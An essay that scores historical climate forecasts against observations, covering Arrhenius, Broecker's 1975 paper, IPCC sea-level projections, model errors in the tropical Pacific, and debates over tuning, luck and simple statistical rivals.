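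The ocean's heat gain helps to rule out a natural cause. An El Niño warms the air with heat from the ocean. If a similar slow fluctuation had caused the warming since the 1970s, the ocean should have lost heat, but it has gained a great deal. At the recent rate of 1.12 watts per square metre of the planet, the ocean takes up about 16 billion trillion joules a year, more than 25 times the energy that people use. The rate at which the Earth gains energy has more than doubled since 1976–1995. A brighter sun would also heat the ocean, so this evidence points to greenhouse gases only when combined with the cooling of the stratosphere.

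### The tropical Pacific

Down To Earth lists five forecasts that came true, but a list of successes can't show how often models fail. The clearest failure in the predicted patterns of warming is in the tropical Pacific. Normally the water is warm in the west and cool in the east, where winds draw up deep water. Models generally predict too much warming in the east. The east has actually warmed only slightly, and the southeastern Pacific has cooled.

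The error is large enough to affect other results. Cool water in the eastern Pacific favours low clouds that reflect sunlight, so the pattern influences how fast the whole Earth warms. This cool water also slowed global warming after 1998.

The cause is in dispute. Aru and colleagues find that human influence has warmed the central and eastern tropical Pacific, but natural variability has offset this warming. They also find that the models overestimate the human part in some areas by more than their method's margin of error. Globally, the difference between the models and the observed human pattern for 1993 to 2022 was about 41 per cent as large as the pattern itself.

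*Human emissions drive recent trends in North Pacific climate variations* (2025), a paper in *Nature*, attributes a related change further north, the recent trend in the Pacific Decadal Oscillation, to human emissions of aerosols and greenhouse gases. The oscillation is a slow swing in North Pacific temperature that most scientists had regarded as natural. According to the paper, researchers missed the connection because models respond too weakly to these emissions.

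The two results partly answer different questions. Aru and colleagues count a change as human only if it follows the global temperature, so they would count a change that followed the rise and fall of Asian or American smoke as natural. The cause matters for forecasts. If the weak warming in the east is a natural swing, it will reverse, and global warming will speed up for a time. If people caused it, it may last, and the models are wrong about something basic.

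### High above the tropics

Models also predict that the air several kilometres above the tropics will warm faster than the surface. As warm, moist air rises, its vapour condenses and releases heat high up. Warmer air holds more vapour, so it releases more heat.

The upper air has warmed, but more slowly than in any of the 39 models that Spencer compared. This is a weakness in the models. It isn't evidence against carbon dioxide as the cause, though critics often use it that way, because surface warming from any source, such as a brighter sun, would warm the upper air by the same mechanism.

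Part of the mismatch in upper-air warming probably comes from errors in modeled sea surface warming. In a hypothetical case, the upper air warms 1.5 times as fast as the surface in both the model and the real world. If the tropical surface warms by 0.20 °C per decade in the model and 0.13 °C in reality, the upper air warms by 0.30 °C in the model and about 0.20 °C in reality. The model substantially overestimates upper-air warming even though its ratio is right. The error in Pacific surface warming would then appear both at the surface and in the upper air.

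Santer and colleagues (2023) give several reasons why the models warm the lower atmosphere too much, including the timing of natural swings in the Pacific, errors in the forcing and in the models' response to it, and possible remaining errors in the satellite data. RealClimate noted in 2021 that nobody had yet corrected the models' upper-air results for errors in the forcing. These explanations may be enough to account for the excess warming, but the predicted rate has failed until someone shows how much each contributes.

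### Arctic sea ice

In 1981 Hansen and colleagues listed the opening of the Northwest Passage, the sea route through the islands of northern Canada, as a possible effect of warming in the twenty-first century. Satellites showed the passage almost free of ice in the summer of 2007.

The pace of Arctic ice loss is harder to judge. The 2025 review of Earth system models cites work by Rosenblum and Eisenman, who found that models from about 2011 matched the historical decline only in runs with too much global warming. Runs with the right amount of warming lost too little ice, so these models underestimated the ice lost per degree of warming.

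Newer data add a test of Arctic winter sea ice, which reached record lows in 2025 and 2026. *Record-low 2025 and 2026 ice extents restore Arctic winter sea-ice decline* compares the drop from one winter to the next with the drops current models produce at 2.8 °C of Arctic warming, the level in 2025. While the ice was growing, the drop lay near the edge of the range that holds 95 per cent of model results. At the winter peak it lay outside that range, though a few model years had drops as large. A single drop is weak evidence of the long-term pace, because a warm winter or unusual winds can cause one.

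### Sea level

The sea rises because water expands as it warms and because ice on land melts into it. Melting sea ice adds almost nothing because it is already floating. To forecast sea level, scientists therefore need to predict how much heat will go into the ocean and how glaciers and ice sheets will behave. In the 1980s, they knew little about ice sheets.

Hansen's 1981 paper warned that warming might erode the West Antarctic ice sheet during the twenty-first century. The ice sheet is now losing ice, but this has so far raised sea level by less than about a centimetre. The warning described only a possibility and gave no rate, so it is too vague to score against observations.

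In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC forecast that under business as usual the sea would rise by about 20 cm by 2030 and 65 cm by the end of the twenty-first century. The average rate over the century would be 6 cm per decade, with a range of 3 to 10. Satellites have measured about 10 cm of rise since 1993, or a little over 3 cm per decade. The forecast for the years before 2030 averages 5 cm per decade, so it has been about 50 per cent too high so far. Part of the error came from the report's temperature forecast, which was also too high. The rise has sped up from about 2 mm a year in the 1990s to more than 4 mm now, and if it continues at the present rate, the total from 1990 to 2030 will be around 14 cm.

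The IPCC's second report, of 1995, did better. Its middle projection was almost 8 cm of sea-level rise over the next thirty years, and about 9 cm occurred. Some errors cancelled here too, because the report underestimated the water coming from the ice sheets by more than 2 cm and must have slightly overestimated the other contributions in total. The ice sheets' contribution is the most likely to grow, so a forecast that underestimates it could be nearly right over thirty years and still fall well short over a century.

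### Results for each pattern

The table gives the year of each main prediction. Entries marked "models" come from climate models in general, not from one early paper.

| Pattern | Prediction | Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratosphere | 1967: cools, and more so higher up | Cooled by 1 to 2 °C between 25 and 50 km, 1986–2022 | Held |
| Arctic | 1896, in words, and 1975, by calculation: warms more than the rest of the Earth | Two to four times the global rate | Held; exact factor uncertain |
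| Land and sea | 1896: land warms about 1.2 times as much | About 1.8 times | Direction held, size too small |
| Seasons in the far north | 1896: summer warms more than winter | Winter warms more | Failed |
| Day and night | 1896: the difference shrinks | Shrank after 1950, little change from 1979 to 2004 | Weakly supported |
| Southern Ocean | 1989: warms very slowly | Little warming, with some cooling | Held, perhaps with help from natural variability |
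| Northern North Atlantic | 1989: warms slowly | A patch has cooled | Direction held, cause unproven |
| Ocean heat | 1979: deep water takes up much of the heat | More than a third of the ocean's gain is below 700 metres | Held |
| Eastern tropical Pacific | Models: strong warming | Weak warming, with cooling in the southeast | Failed so far |
| High above the tropics | Models: warms faster than the surface | Warmed more slowly than in the models | Rate too high |
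| Arctic sea ice | Models: shrinks as the Earth warms | Shrank more for each degree than in the models of about 2011 | Direction held, pace too slow |
| Sea level, first IPCC report | 1990: about 5 cm per decade to 2030 | A little over 3 cm per decade | Too high, but within its range |
| Sea level, second IPCC report | 1995: almost 8 cm in thirty years | About 9 cm | Held, partly because errors cancelled |

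## Whether the successes were skill or luck

Most of the old projections had good skill scores, around 0.7, but a good score can come from luck. Errors may have cancelled out, the forecast used for comparison may have been too easy to beat, or the modellers may have adjusted their models to match temperatures they already knew. The projections may also have been right about the same event, in which case the 17 projections would count as only a few independent successes.

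### Two errors in opposite directions

In the 1970s Manabe, Mitchell, Benton and Broecker all forecast roughly the right warming because two mistakes offset each other. They ignored how the ocean slows warming, which made the response too strong, and they left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak.

The published skill scores allow a rough estimate of both errors, because a projection's warming is its forcing multiplied by its response to forcing. The scores for the first three forecasts don't show whether the projected warming was too high or too low, so the table gives both possibilities.

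| Forecast | Warming ÷ observed | Response ÷ observed | Forcing ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 or 1.16 | 1.49 | 0.56 or 0.78 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 or 1.09 | 1.59 | 0.57 or 0.69 |
| Benton, 1970 | 0.78 or 1.22 | 1.37 | 0.57 or 0.89 |
| Broecker, 1975 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 0.90 |

Mitchell was the luckiest, because his errors largely cancelled. His response was about 60 per cent too strong and his forcing about 40 per cent too weak, and his forecast scored 0.91. If his forcing had been too strong by the same factor, he would have forecast about two and a half times the observed warming and scored below zero. Broecker needed much less luck, since his forcing was only about 10 per cent too weak.

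Later modellers included the ocean and several other gases, so they couldn't benefit from this cancellation. Gavin Schmidt points out that the simple models published before 1988 and the three-dimensional ones that followed both did well, and takes this as a sign that today's models are right for mostly the right reasons. McKitrick (2020) disputes that the reasons are mostly right. Schmidt's argument is stronger for the later models, which did better than the early ones on warming per unit of forcing.

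### Broecker's forecast of 1975

Wallace Broecker, a geochemist at Columbia University, wrote *Climatic change* to explain why the Earth had been cooling while carbon dioxide rose. His forecast added a natural cycle to the warming from carbon dioxide.

Broecker assumed that fuel burning would grow by 3 per cent a year and that half the carbon dioxide it released would stay in the air. This gave concentrations of 373 ppm in 2000 and 403 ppm in 2010. He then allowed 0.3 °C of warming for each 10 per cent rise in the gas, based on Manabe and Wetherald's estimate of 2.4 °C for a doubling. His table put the total warming from carbon dioxide at about 0.35 °C in 1975 and 1.10 °C in 2010.

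Broecker took the natural cycle from an ice core drilled at Camp Century, in north-western Greenland. Snow that falls in colder air contains slightly less of the heavy form of oxygen, so the layers of ice record past temperatures. The Danish scientist Willi Dansgaard and his colleagues had found cycles of 80 and 180 years in this record. Broecker shrank the swings to a quarter of their size because temperatures in the far north vary more than the global average. He chose that factor so that the cycles and the warming from carbon dioxide together matched the past century's temperatures, then extended the cycles into the future.

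The fitted cycles implied that the natural cooling would end in about 1990. Broecker also looked at how long the cooling had lasted after each of nine earlier warm peaks, which suggested an end between 1965 and 1995, with an average of 1975. He concluded that the cooling would probably end within a decade or so and that rapid warming would follow.

The warming began in 1976–77, a year or two after the paper appeared. *Wallace Broecker's Amazing 1975 Paper* (2011) compares his projected warming of 0.75 °C from 1975 to 2010 with 0.68 °C in NASA's record and 0.63 °C in the Hadley Centre's. Those figures give skill scores of 0.90 and 0.81, compared with 0.85 in the 2020 study. In *Happy 35th birthday, global warming!* on the RealClimate blog, Stefan (2010) also credits Broecker with correctly predicting that carbon dioxide would push temperatures beyond the range of the past 1,000 years.

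But there was no such global cycle, as Broecker himself explained in a 2017 paper, *When climate change predictions are right for the wrong reasons*. Ice cores from southern and central Greenland showed no cycles of 80 or 180 years. The Camp Century record turned out to resemble the North Atlantic Oscillation, a seesaw in air pressure that affects the weather around that ocean, and he thought the oscillation had probably influenced the make-up of the snow. The record therefore couldn't stand in for global temperature, and he called his successful prediction "dumb luck".

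He was lucky about when the warming would begin, which depended on the cycle. But the cycle had little effect on how much warming there would be, because carbon dioxide alone accounts for the whole 0.75 °C in his table (1.10 less 0.35).

The amount of warming Broecker predicted depended on which sensitivity he chose. Published estimates of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from 0.8 to 3.6 °C. With his method, they would have given between 0.25 and 1.1 °C of warming from 1975 to 2010, and both ends of that range would have scored below 0.4. Broecker picked the most widely used estimate, which also had the best physics behind it. He reported that the difference between it and Rasool and Schneider's 0.8 °C had been largely resolved.

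dana1981 (2011), in *Like a Fine Wine, Climate Science Ages Well*, a post on the Skeptical Science website, calls Broecker both fortunate and smart. The post attributes the good fortune to the cooling from aerosols, which roughly offset the warming from gases he had left out. Nic Lewis's estimate of the total forcing makes this doubtful. The post also says that he anticipated the rise in carbon dioxide very closely. He did for 2000, but from 1975 to 2010 his concentration rises by about 75 ppm and the real one rose by 59.

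If no natural cycle caused the mid-century cooling, something else must have hidden the warming. In *Wally Broecker's Intuition*, the historian Spencer Weart attributes this to industrial smog and argues that Broecker was right to sense that something was holding the warming back. When regulations stopped the smog from increasing, the warming appeared. Weart's account is generous to Broecker, whose abstract begins by wrongly assuming that man-made dust is unimportant. His forecast succeeded because the dust stopped increasing at about the time he expected his natural cycle to turn.

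In 2017 Broecker added that there had been less to explain than he had thought. He estimated that carbon dioxide should have warmed the Earth by only about 0.1 °C from 1959 to 1975, too little to notice when temperatures can change by 0.3 °C from one year to the next.

Broecker still wanted to know why the warming began so suddenly. Chemical records in a Galápagos coral, together with sea temperatures, suggest less deep water was rising to the surface of the eastern Pacific after 1976. Broecker suggested that the ocean may then have absorbed less of the heat, but said the physics remained unclear. If he was right about the Pacific, a natural change helped make his forecast appear accurate, but it was not the natural change he had predicted.

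### What the rivals would have said in 1970

The skill score measures a prediction against a forecast of no change, which is easy to beat when the Earth is warming. A fairer test would compare the physics-based predictions with those from other methods available at the time.

The next table applies several of them to 1970–2000, when the Earth warmed by about 0.5 °C. The figure for continued cooling is an assumption, because the records of the time differed on how large the cooling was.

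| Method | Forecast for 1970–2000 | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 °C | 0 |
| The recent cooling continues, at an assumed 0.03 °C per decade | −0.1 °C | −0.2 |
| The trend since 1880 continues, at 0.04 °C per decade | +0.12 °C | 0.24 |
| Natural cycles alone | Warming or cooling, depending on when the cycle turns | |
| Carbon dioxide and Manabe and Wetherald's sensitivity, as used by Sawyer in 1972 | +0.6 °C | 0.80 |

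Predictions based on physics did far better than the others. Hausfather and colleagues call the skill of the 1970s models particularly impressive because there was little evidence of warming at the time. The temperature record alone gave no reason to expect half a degree of warming by 2000.

Extrapolating past temperatures became a much better way to forecast once the warming had started. The Earth warmed at a fairly steady rate from the mid-1970s to about 2014. A forecaster in 1990 who extended that trend could have been more accurate than the IPCC's first projection, which was 37 per cent too warm. But a trend estimated from 15 years of data has an uncertainty of about 0.1 °C per decade, so the forecaster would also have needed some luck.

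A long record can also mislead. In 2014, Vipul Naik forecast warming from the temperature record alone. He divided the warming since 1850 by the number of years and got 0.54 °C per century. A straight line fitted to all the years gave about 0.4 °C. He wrote that a complicated model isn't ready for forecasting until it consistently beats simple methods like these. These methods have done badly since 2014. At 0.54 °C per century the Earth would warm by less than 0.03 °C in five years, but the average for 2016–2025 was 0.17 °C above the average for 2011–2020. The line was too flat because it gave as much weight to the nineteenth century, when carbon dioxide was rising slowly, as to recent decades.

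According to dana1981, the geologist Don Easterbrook had been predicting imminent cooling since about 2000, based on past cycles alone, with no effect from carbon dioxide. By 2010 his projections, the last made in 2008, were 0.3 to 0.5 °C too low. Broecker's 1975 projection, which included both a false cycle and the effect of carbon dioxide, was within 0.2 °C.

### The case for "no change"

Some forecasting specialists think a forecast of no change is hard to beat. Green, Armstrong and Soon (2009), in *Validity of Climate Change Forecasting for Public Policy Decision Making*, used each year's global temperature since 1850 as the forecast for every later year, up to 100 years ahead. This gave 10,750 forecasts. The average error was 0.18 °C after 20 years and 0.24 °C after 50. They argued that errors this small wouldn't have concerned policymakers, so even a perfect forecast would be of little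 use.

Next they tested the IPCC's rate of 0.03 °C a year. From 1992 to 2008 its errors were 98 per cent as large as those of a forecast of no change, or 84 per cent when they repeated the test from every possible starting year. They acknowledged that seventeen years is too short to show much, so they also applied the rate to 1851–1975, where its errors were more than seven times as large as those of the no-change forecast.

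Green and colleagues' second test isn't fair to the IPCC, whose rate was meant for a century of heavy fuel burning. From the middle of the nineteenth century to 1975, carbon dioxide rose from about 285 to 331 ppm, or 0.22 of a doubling. With a transient climate response of 1.8 °C, that rise would have warmed the Earth by about 0.4 °C in 125 years, or 0.003 °C a year. The physics behind the IPCC's rate therefore implies warming only a tenth as fast during the test period.

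Their average errors have the same weakness, because most of the years they cover came before the rapid rise in carbon dioxide. The largest error, 1.08 °C, was for 1998, near the end of their record.

Green and colleagues also predicted that every year for the rest of this century would be within 0.5 °C of 2008. At NASA's recent trend of 0.23 °C per decade, the Earth would have warmed by 0.37 °C by 2024, and that year was another 0.15 °C above the human-caused level. This would make 2024 0.52 °C warmer than 2008 if 2008 was an average year, but a La Niña made 2008 cool, so the difference would have been larger. The forecast therefore almost certainly failed after 16 years. In a later working paper, *Evidence-based Forecasting for Climate Change*, Green and Soon still conclude that predictions of dangerous warming don't meet the standards of evidence-based forecasting.

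Fildes and Kourentzes (2011), in *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, compared simple statistical methods with a climate model from Britain's Hadley Centre. They found the simple methods at least as accurate at forecasting global temperature 10 to 20 years ahead. They recommended combining the two because the statistical trends contained information that the climate model's forecasts lacked.

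The oceanographer Noel Keenlyside (2011), in *Commentary on “Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change”*, replied that the scores changed a great deal with the period chosen, because the test contained few independent events. He also argued that a poor ten-year forecast is weak evidence against a hundred-year forecast. Warming over the coming decade depends heavily on the present state of the ocean, which the IPCC's models of the time weren't designed to include, while warming over the coming century depends mostly on forcing.

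Fildes and Kourentzes accept part of this. They write that a model meant for carbon dioxide levels far above any in the record should be judged on tests of its separate physical parts as well as on its past accuracy. A statistical trend has no such parts, so examining it would not reveal that its cause is about to change.

### Tuning

A model can match past temperatures because its makers adjusted it until it did. In an invented example, greenhouse gases have added 2.0 watts per square metre and the Earth has warmed by 0.8 °C. One modeller assumes that aerosols offset 0.4 watts and that the Earth warms by 0.5 °C for each remaining watt. Another assumes that aerosols offset 1.0 watt and that the Earth warms by 0.8 °C per watt. Both models reproduce the 0.8 °C. If greenhouse gases then add another 1.5 watts and aerosols stay the same, the first model warms by 0.75 °C and the second by 1.2 °C.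 Later temperatures can therefore show which modeller was right, which the match with the past couldn't do.

Modellers can't tune a forecast to temperatures that don't exist yet. Modern models are harder to judge. Fildes and Kourentzes explain that modellers sometimes calculate an uncertain number, such as one describing clouds, from physics, and sometimes tune it to observations. Comparing a tuned model with those same observations is, in their words, an "in-sample" test, which can confirm the model only weakly. Keenlyside nevertheless says that confidence in the models comes from their ability to reproduce the climate change observed so far. That ability justifies confidence only to the extent that modellers didn't use the same record to build the models.

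The curve in Broecker's paper follows the temperatures of the previous century well, but he had sized its cycles to make it do so, and they later proved to be false. He took the sensitivity of 2.4 °C from Manabe and Wetherald's calculation instead of fitting it to those temperatures, and that part of the forecast has lasted.

The forecasts of the early 1970s are the clearest test of skill because the recent temperature record showed cooling at the time, so nobody could have predicted strong warming by tuning a model to it.

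Even a forecast made in advance can look better than it deserves for a while. Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) discuss this in emails about an old study of resource depletion, in *Can we know what to do about AI?*. Naik had pointed out to them that models usually do well in the near term because their makers design them to, so it is stronger evidence of skill if a model's predictions get better with time. The predictions in Hansen's scenario B did get better, overstating the warming by about half up to 2017 but by only about a quarter up to 2025. However, part of the improvement came from cleaner air, which he hadn't predicted.

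### Seventeen scores and one Earth

The 17 projections came from a small circle of people. Nine had Manabe (two), Schneider (two) or Hansen (five) as an author. Another three are the IPCC's projections of 1990, 1995 and 2001, which it made with simple models tuned to the results of larger ones. Of the other five, Sawyer's and Broecker's used Manabe and Wetherald's estimate of climate sensitivity.

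Today's models aren't independent either. Fildes and Kourentzes note that modelling groups share methods, data and computing limits, and that researchers tend to discard or play down results that look strange. Agreement among thirty models is therefore less reassuring than it would be if the models were independent.

The tests also overlap, because all six forecasts from 1970 to 1975 succeeded or failed on the same event, the return of warming in the 1970s. As Keenlyside says, there is only one realisation of the climate, so nobody can rerun the twentieth century to see whether warming would always resume in 1976.

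Over 20 or 30 years, natural ups and downs in temperature are large enough for rather different projections all to count as consistent with the observations. Roger Pielke Jr., a researcher on science policy, therefore has a point in objecting to the claim that Hansen's 1988 projection and the IPCC's projections of 1990, 1995, 2001 and 2007 were all "right". He mocked the claim because, he argued, the projections contradict one another. But they assumed different scenarios, so they can give different temperatures and still have similar physics.

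Another reader, George Tselioudis, drew a different lesson from the scores. He wrote that greenhouse gases have dominated the past 50 years so thoroughly that even models with no real ocean circulation and very crude clouds could capture the trend. This helps explain the success of simple models without appealing to luck. It also means a good score for the global average is weak evidence that a modern model represents clouds and currents correctly.

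The physicist Jonathan Katz (2016) asked in *Pictures of climate change* whether Arrhenius made a lucky guess or whether warming is so robust that even the crudest estimate comes close. Arrhenius's estimate of climate sensitivity was within a factor of two or three of modern estimates, but this was mostly luck, because his faulty absorption data compensated for a model that was too simple. The calculation became robust only with Manabe and Wetherald in 1967.

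Katz also pointed out that large computer models had failed to predict how fuel targets would behave at the National Ignition Facility, an American laser-fusion laboratory, and that the climate is more complicated than these targets. His warning applies better to regional forecasts of drought and flood than to the global average temperature, which forecasters predicted fairly well without large models.

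### Planning decades ahead

In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, asked Jonah Sinick to look at historical attempts to plan for events decades away, to learn whether such planning can be useful. Arrhenius was one of the cases.

Sinick thought Arrhenius's physics was surprisingly good given the information available, and noted that scientists still use the same relation between carbon dioxide and temperature. But he said Arrhenius badly underestimated how fast people would burn fuel, guessing that carbon dioxide would take 3,000 years to double. He also faulted Arrhenius for thinking that warming would be good for people. Sinick added that if people had believed Arrhenius and burned more fuel to improve the climate, they would have done harm.

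Callendar, like Arrhenius, believed warming would be beneficial. In 1938 he expected it to help farmers at the northern edge of cultivation and to hold off the return of the glaciers. Neither view was foolish given the warming each man expected. Callendar forecast less than half a degree by the end of the twenty-first century, and Arrhenius thought people would have thousands of years to get used to his 5 or 6 °C. They were wrong about the benefits partly because they underestimated how fast people would burn fuel.

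In the emails behind the review, Sinick was unsure what to conclude. He first wrote that the case should make people doubt the value of predicting the far future, since the world had largely ignored Arrhenius where he was right and would have done harm by following his advice. Later the same day he called it "a striking example" of someone making a controversial prediction decades ahead and turning out to be right.

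The review is a little too generous about the physics. Sinick didn't mention the faulty moonlight data. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, had started from a draft saying that Arrhenius predicted the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to within 2 °C, but Arrhenius's average of 5.4 °C is 2.4 °C above the modern best estimate. Sinick was too critical, however, in thinking that Arrhenius had mostly ignored the other things that warming would change, because Arrhenius had recalculated the water vapour at every step.

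Some readers of the review objected that Arrhenius had discovered how temperature depends on carbon dioxide, not forecast the future. They compared this to Newton working out how gravity acts on falling objects. A scientist can discover a law of nature without knowing when its conditions will be met. On this view, Arrhenius's success is no evidence that anyone can foresee inventions, economies or governments. Another reader replied that it is at least weak evidence, because a correct law lets people predict part of the future.

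Early forecasts were mostly better on the physics of warming than on human emissions. Arrhenius's estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide was too high by a factor of nearly two, but his estimate of how long the doubling would take was off by a factor of about 16. Physicists' estimates of the warming were close to the modern value by 1967, while emissions forecasts were still wrong in the 1980s. Some errors were about nature, however, as most scientists were wrong until the late 1950s about how much carbon dioxide the ocean would absorb.

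Unlike molecules, people also react to forecasts and to one another. Green and colleagues cite a bet as a warning against believing that "things have changed". In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over ten years, and all five became cheaper. The bet is a good argument against extrapolating a recent rise in prices, since high prices encourage people to find more of a metal or use something else. It also applies to the emissions forecasts, which went wrong when oil became expensive. But it is a poor argument against predictions of warming from a given amount of carbon dioxide, because people's reactions don't change how much infrared the gas absorbs.

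A forecast of human affairs can still be worth making if its author states the conditions. Sinick at first dismissed *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study of population and resources, as a failed prophecy. When he read the book, he found that its main claim was conditional, much like a climate projection: society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. He decided that both its critics and its defenders had misrepresented it.

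Green and colleagues set a stricter standard for acting on any forecast. They argue that governments need valid forecasts of the temperature, of the harm it will do and of what each policy will achieve, and that without all three, climate policy has no scientific basis. Arrhenius would have failed to forecast the harm. But a government that waited for certainty on all three would in effect be betting on no change. In his notes on a book by the statistician Nate Silver, Sinick recorded the opposite argument, that uncertainty can justify action because the outcome may be worse than expected.

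These forecasts are all hard to improve because it takes so long to check them. Sinick also noted that people predict better when they soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day. Stouffer and Manabe published their check of the 1989 ocean model in 2017, 28 years later, and still wanted a longer record for the Southern Ocean.
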